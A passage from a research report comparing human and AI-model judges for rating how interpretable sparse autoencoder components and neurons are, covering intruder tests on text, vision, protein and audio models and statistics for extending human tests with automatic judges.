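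Other researchers ask the judge for a grade. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads the passages that most strongly activate a component, describes what they have in common and scores the component according to a written rubric. The study sensibly checked GPT-4o's annotations against human ones. But a grade has the same weakness as a person's rating of a label, because neither has a correct answer to check it against.

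### The same test for people and a model

A judge that predicts activations from a label may fail because the label is bad, even if the component is easy to recognise. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore went back to the intruder test, which needs no label. They regard human evaluation as the gold standard and consider model judges valid only insofar as their scores correlate strongly with people's.

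The test used sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each trial tested one component with five passages of 32 tokens. Four passages activated the component, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other components but not this one. The activating tokens were highlighted, as were some random tokens in the intruder. The four activating passages in a trial came from the same tenth of the component's activation range, and the trials covered all ten tenths, so the test included weak activations as well as strong ones.

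Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 components. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the components scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores.

The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlations with the human scores for several judges and tasks.

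| Judge and task | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, intruder test | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0, intruder test | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B, intruder test | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, intruder test | 0.77 |
| Language model with a label, judging highlighted tokens | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, intruder test | 0.64 |
| Language model with a label, judging whole passages (detection) | 0.50 |
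| Small embedding model, comparing passages | 0.48 |

The embedding model in the bottom row has only 22 million parameters. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the score depends on whether a new activating passage lies closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. It is very fast, but Paulo and Belrose suspect that it responds to the passage as a whole and is largely insensitive to the highlighted tokens. Detection, which made large-scale evaluation affordable, did only slightly better. An automatic score that takes little compute may therefore be a poor measure of what people can recognise, even when one that takes more is a good measure.

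The human judges in this comparison were the researchers, who know much better than most people what sparse autoencoder components tend to look like. They also saw only 10 to 20 trials for most components. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, a component's score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. This noise probably makes the measured correlation lower than the true one.

Paulo and Belrose also compared two people's scores on 40 components and found a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. This is limited evidence that Claude agrees with a person as well as another person would, because each component had only three to five trials. With four trials, the only possible scores are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

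The four larger language models agreed with each other more closely (0.85–0.91) than with people (0.77–0.84), partly because the models' scores, based on 100 trials each, contain less noise. The models may also share tendencies that people don't have, so agreement from a second model doesn't independently confirm that people would agree.

### The right order at the wrong level

A high correlation between human and model scores doesn't mean the scores match. Suppose people score 90%, 70% and 50% on three components, and a model judge scores 70%, 50% and 30%. The rank correlation is 1. But if a researcher calls a component interpretable when its score is at least 60%, two components pass on the human scores and only one on the model's.

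In Paulo and Belrose's study, people mostly scored higher than the model. They call this good news because it suggests that the model wasn't finding convoluted patterns that people would miss. The result is reassuring, but people may also have scored higher because they learned during the test. The model started afresh on every trial, whereas a person who saw the same component 15 times could learn what it responds to. Paulo and Belrose mixed up the order of the components to reduce this effect, but they couldn't eliminate it. Testing each person only once on each component would show how much of the gap comes from learning.

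The size of the error can also vary with activation strength. In another version of the test, all five passages activated the component and the intruder differed only in how strongly. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak intruder among very strong passages 51% of the time, but a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong passage looked like the clearest member of the group. A judge may therefore be reliable for one combination of passages but systematically wrong for another.

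### Image similarity in place of viewers

The vision experiments described earlier left a large set of human answers, which researchers can use to check an automatic judge without recruiting anyone. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of collecting these answers at $12,000. Their replacement for the participants is a simple rule. If $x_1,\dots,x_9$ are the nine reference images that most strongly activate a unit, the rule gives each of the two test images $x$ the score

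$$\max_{k=1,\dots,9}\operatorname{sim}(x,x_k)$$

and picks the one with the higher score. In other words, it picks the test image that closely resembles at least one reference image. The similarity comes from LPIPS, a measure that compares how an image-recognition network represents two images and weights the differences to match human perception.

The rule predicted people's choices with an AUROC of up to 0.71 (guessing gives 0.5) for the first two of four groups of layers in ResNet-50. It did worse for the later layers. This may be because early units respond to colours and textures, which LPIPS can compare, while later units respond to things such as "pets", which can look very different from each other. Klindt and colleagues call the rule a good first proxy for human perception, but sensibly restrict their further analysis to an early layer.

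They then use a related score, the average similarity of the five images that activate a direction most strongly, to argue that directions found by clustering are more interpretable than individual neurons. The check against people doesn't quite apply here, because the human answers concerned neurons in a network trained on ImageNet, while the clustered directions came from one trained on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller pictures. No one had tested people on such directions. Clustering also groups images that the network represents similarly, so it might raise a similarity score more than it raises people's ability to recognise what the images share.

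In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated the same sets of four synthetic images for each of 100 randomly chosen components. They scored how clearly the images shared a concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which of three methods had produced them. Each of the six raters gave the same method the highest average score. This is encouraging, but with only three methods, two models choosing at random would both match the people's first choice one time in nine. The scores also measure only how clear a set of images looks, and a clear image can misrepresent the component, as it did when the sabotaged network produced doughnuts for a feather unit.

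Zimmermann and colleagues released their human answers partly so that others could build a model that predicts interpretability and then train networks to score well on it. But a network trained this way may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. If the model rewards images that look alike, for example, training might produce components that each respond to one background colour. A correlation with human answers measured on ordinary networks wouldn't reveal this, so people would have to test the new network.

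### Passing without recognising the component

A judge can also find the intruder by a cue that has little to do with what the researcher wants to test. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw four stretches of protein that activated a component and one that did not, with the activating positions highlighted. It could also read the protein's name and some notes on its biology.

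Over 5,640 trials on 141 components, Claude found the intruder 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted succeeded 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 components that Claude got right in at least half of the trials, 16 also passed with the rule. The test therefore mostly detected whether a component responds consistently to one kind of amino acid.

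As Jedryszek and Crook point out, that is a real property of a component, and a person could understand it. But it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a structure or a biological function. The prompt may have contributed, because it instructed Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids highlighted, so that the judge has to rely on something else.

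They also tested the judge on 20 components with a known answer, each of which responds to one amino acid. Claude was right only 17% of the time when its reply was limited to 16 tokens, but 97% of the time with 512. Without these controls, they could have mistaken the effect of a short token limit for a lack of interpretable components. However, the controls show only that the judge can recognise components that respond to amino acids. To find out whether it can also recognise structural or functional components, they would have needed known examples of those.

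Text tests can contain similar cues. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate scores, and suggests ways to remove them. The random highlighting in the intruder may be such a shortcut in Paulo and Belrose's test. If a component usually responds to nouns, a passage with "of" highlighted stands out whatever the nouns mean. The cue can't be very strong for every component, since one in seven scored below 30%. Highlighting the tokens that activate some other component would still be fairer.

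For voices, the equivalent of the amino-acid rule is a program that measures each clip's average pitch and picks the one furthest from the rest. Similar programs could use loudness, duration or background noise. If one of them does as well as the model judge, the judge's score isn't evidence that the component represents anything more complex. An audio-language model can also judge by the words, so all the clips should contain the same sentence.

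### When lay people cannot judge the items

Proteins raise a more basic problem, because most people don't know what a stretch of amino acids does. They might still pass the intruder test, since biologists write each amino acid as a letter and anyone can see that four stretches have an H highlighted and one has an L. By the earlier definition, such a component is verifiable by people, even though they have understood nothing about the protein.

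One solution is to recruit biologists. Another is to turn the label into a prediction and check it against facts that don't come from the model, as Jedryszek and Crook did with existing databases. For example, a component labelled "fires on zinc-coordination residues" should be active unusually often where a protein is known to hold a zinc atom.

Their judge model had written labels for the 17 components that passed the intruder test. Each label named the right amino acid, as expected, since the model had seen the highlighted letters. The biological context was right in 11 of the 16 cases they could test. For the context test, they compared each position only with others that had the same amino acid, so a component couldn't pass by responding to that amino acid everywhere. One component responded to a three-letter sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. It was active at 9 of the 23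 places where the sequence occurred, which is 114 times its general rate for that amino acid.

A component that failed the intruder test, with a score of 42%, was also associated with zinc. An intruder test can therefore miss a component that has a correct and useful description.

In a field like this, it is reasonable to call a component interpretable if specialists can understand its description and the description correctly predicts when the component is active. This definition still involves people, but they don't have to recognise anything by eye. The component that switches at a pitch of 200 Hz would also qualify. However, the method can only confirm what the databases already contain, so a component that represents an undiscovered function would fail until someone identified that function in the laboratory. The associations also don't establish that Boltz-1 uses these components to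 make its predictions.

### Judges for sound

The simplest automatic judge for audio labels is CLAP, the model that measures how similar two sounds are and can also compare a sound with a text. Singh and colleagues used it to score how well each label matched the clips that activated a component. They suggest discarding labels that score below some threshold, but acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations as a measure.

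Singh and colleagues had four versions of Gemini label the components, and the oldest, Flash 1.5, received the highest CLAP scores. That model may have written the best labels, or it may have used words that CLAP happens to match well with music. CLAP scores and people's confidence ratings were higher for tags from Essentia's classifiers than for Gemini's labels, but both measures can favour tags that are too broad. Singh and colleagues' finding that later layers of the larger MusicGen model have more interpretable components is based only on CLAP scores, so it needs a listening test.

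An audio-language model can take the same forced-choice test as a listener, but only if it can extract the relevant differences from the sound. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) separates this ability from reasoning. In one of its 201 multiple-choice questions, a car drives past a microphone, and the model has to work out the car's speed from the change in its engine's pitch. The researchers can give the model the physical rule as text, and then the two pitches as well.

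| What Gemini-3.8-flash received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Question and rule, no audio | 23.9% |
| Question and audio | 29.3% |
| Question, audio and rule | 31.3% |
| Question, audio, rule and the relevant observations as text | 98.5% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The model could evidently answer the questions once it had the observations, but it rarely got them from the recording. Its performance from the audio alone depended on the type of sound. It identified 10 of 12 vowels but correctly answered only 5 of 20 questions about the resonance of a container.

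These results don't show that Gemini is a worse judge than a person. Few people could estimate two engine pitches accurately enough to calculate a speed, and Wei and colleagues say that their benchmark still needs a listening study. The benchmark also leaves out timbre and texture, the qualities that matter for a creaky or breathy voice, because they are hard to describe in a sentence.

SonicBench (2026), which Wei and colleagues cite, compares models with listeners on two-choice questions about 12 basic properties of sound, such as pitch, loudness and location. Listeners were right about 91% of the time, while most audio-language models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the models often contained the information. A small classifier that read the output of a model's audio encoder was right at least 60% of the time, even for properties on which the complete model did about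 as well as guessing. So if such a model fails an intruder test, the clips may still sound obviously different to people.

The label test by Diwan and colleagues is more direct evidence about interpretability. Gemini's screening helped discard bad labels, but passing it did not guarantee that listeners could use a label well. Comparing Gemini's and listeners' intruder scores on the same voice components would show whether audio has a correlation similar to the 0.85 found for text.

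### Who judged the neurons?

Two publications from late 2026 claim that single neurons in language models are mostly understandable. Both appeared earlier in this report as arguments against needing sparse autoencoders. Readers can easily mistake their main figures for results from tests with people.

Cammarata's 90% estimate comes from what the essay calls "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata personally examined some smaller sets of neurons more closely and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. This is valuable evidence, but it is the judgement of an expert who had specialised tools and was free to decide what counts as one job. The task had no correct answers to score against, and the result doesn't show what an outsider would recognise.

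The essay contrasts the new figure of 90% with two from 2023. In an Anthropic study, the median neuron in a small model scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an automated OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. The networks, tools and standards have all changed since then, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't show how much clearer neurons have become.

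In the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons and a judge model tested them. The judge was 95% accurate when the foils were random text, the easiest kind. A stricter test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain accurate information about strong activations. It doesn't show whether a person could use them to make the same predictions, but researchers could test that by giving people the same passages and descriptions.

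The 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap is for cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once. It doesn't measure how well anyone can predict when a neuron will be active. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both in text about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts seem unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. A judge that saw only the contexts would probably conclude that the neuron mixes two concepts.

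In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Claude agent or a similarity search chose neurons using automated descriptions and other readouts. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For a safety monitor, this kind of result can be more useful than a listening or reading test, because the monitor only has to detect harmful text. The result supports the claim that the descriptions are useful to another model, but it doesn't directly measure what people understand.

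In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person trying to follow a single prediction would have to read far more labels in the larger model.

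### When a model can stand in for people

The most defensible use of a model judge is to extend a human test. Suppose that people test $n$ randomly chosen components, and the judge tests those as well as many others, $N$ in all. A researcher can estimate the average human score for the whole set as

$$\hat h=\bar h_n+b\,(\bar m_N-\bar m_n),$$

where $\bar h_n$ is the average human score, $\bar m_n$ and $\bar m_N$ are the judge's averages on the small and large sets, and $b$ is the slope of the line that best predicts human scores from the judge's. The formula corrects a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the estimate is about as precise as a human test of

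$$\frac{1}{(1-\rho^2)/n+\rho^2/N}$$

components. With $n=56$, $N=10{,}000$ and the correlation of 0.84 for Claude's intruder scores, this comes to about 188 components. The judge more than triples the value of the human data. With the embedding model's correlation of 0.48, it comes to only 73, so the automatic scores add little.

The judge is less useful for judging a single component. If human scores vary between components with a standard deviation of 30 points, a prediction from a judge with a correlation of 0.84 will typically be off by about 16 points. Some of that error is noise in the human scores, but it is large enough to put many components on the wrong side of a threshold. People can still use the judge to choose which components to test first, provided that they also test some of those it rejects.

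Selecting components before testing needs the same precaution. Jedryszek and Crook tried to save money by sending the judge only components that recurred when they retrained the autoencoder. Of these, 53% passed the intruder test, compared with 12% of all components. But the filter discarded almost half of the components that would have passed, including four of the five associated with a specific biological function.

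The correlation also has to come from the same kind of test the judge will be used for. A judge checked on text, or on the strongest clips with random foils, may do much worse on voices or on foils from a similar component. For a voice model, a researcher could have listeners test 40 randomly chosen components and give the judge the same clips. If the scores agree closely, and the judge clearly beats the programs that measure pitch and loudness, the judge can reasonably score the remaining components. If the judge scores near chance where listeners do well, the researcher can't tell from its low scores on the remaining components whether people could hear them.
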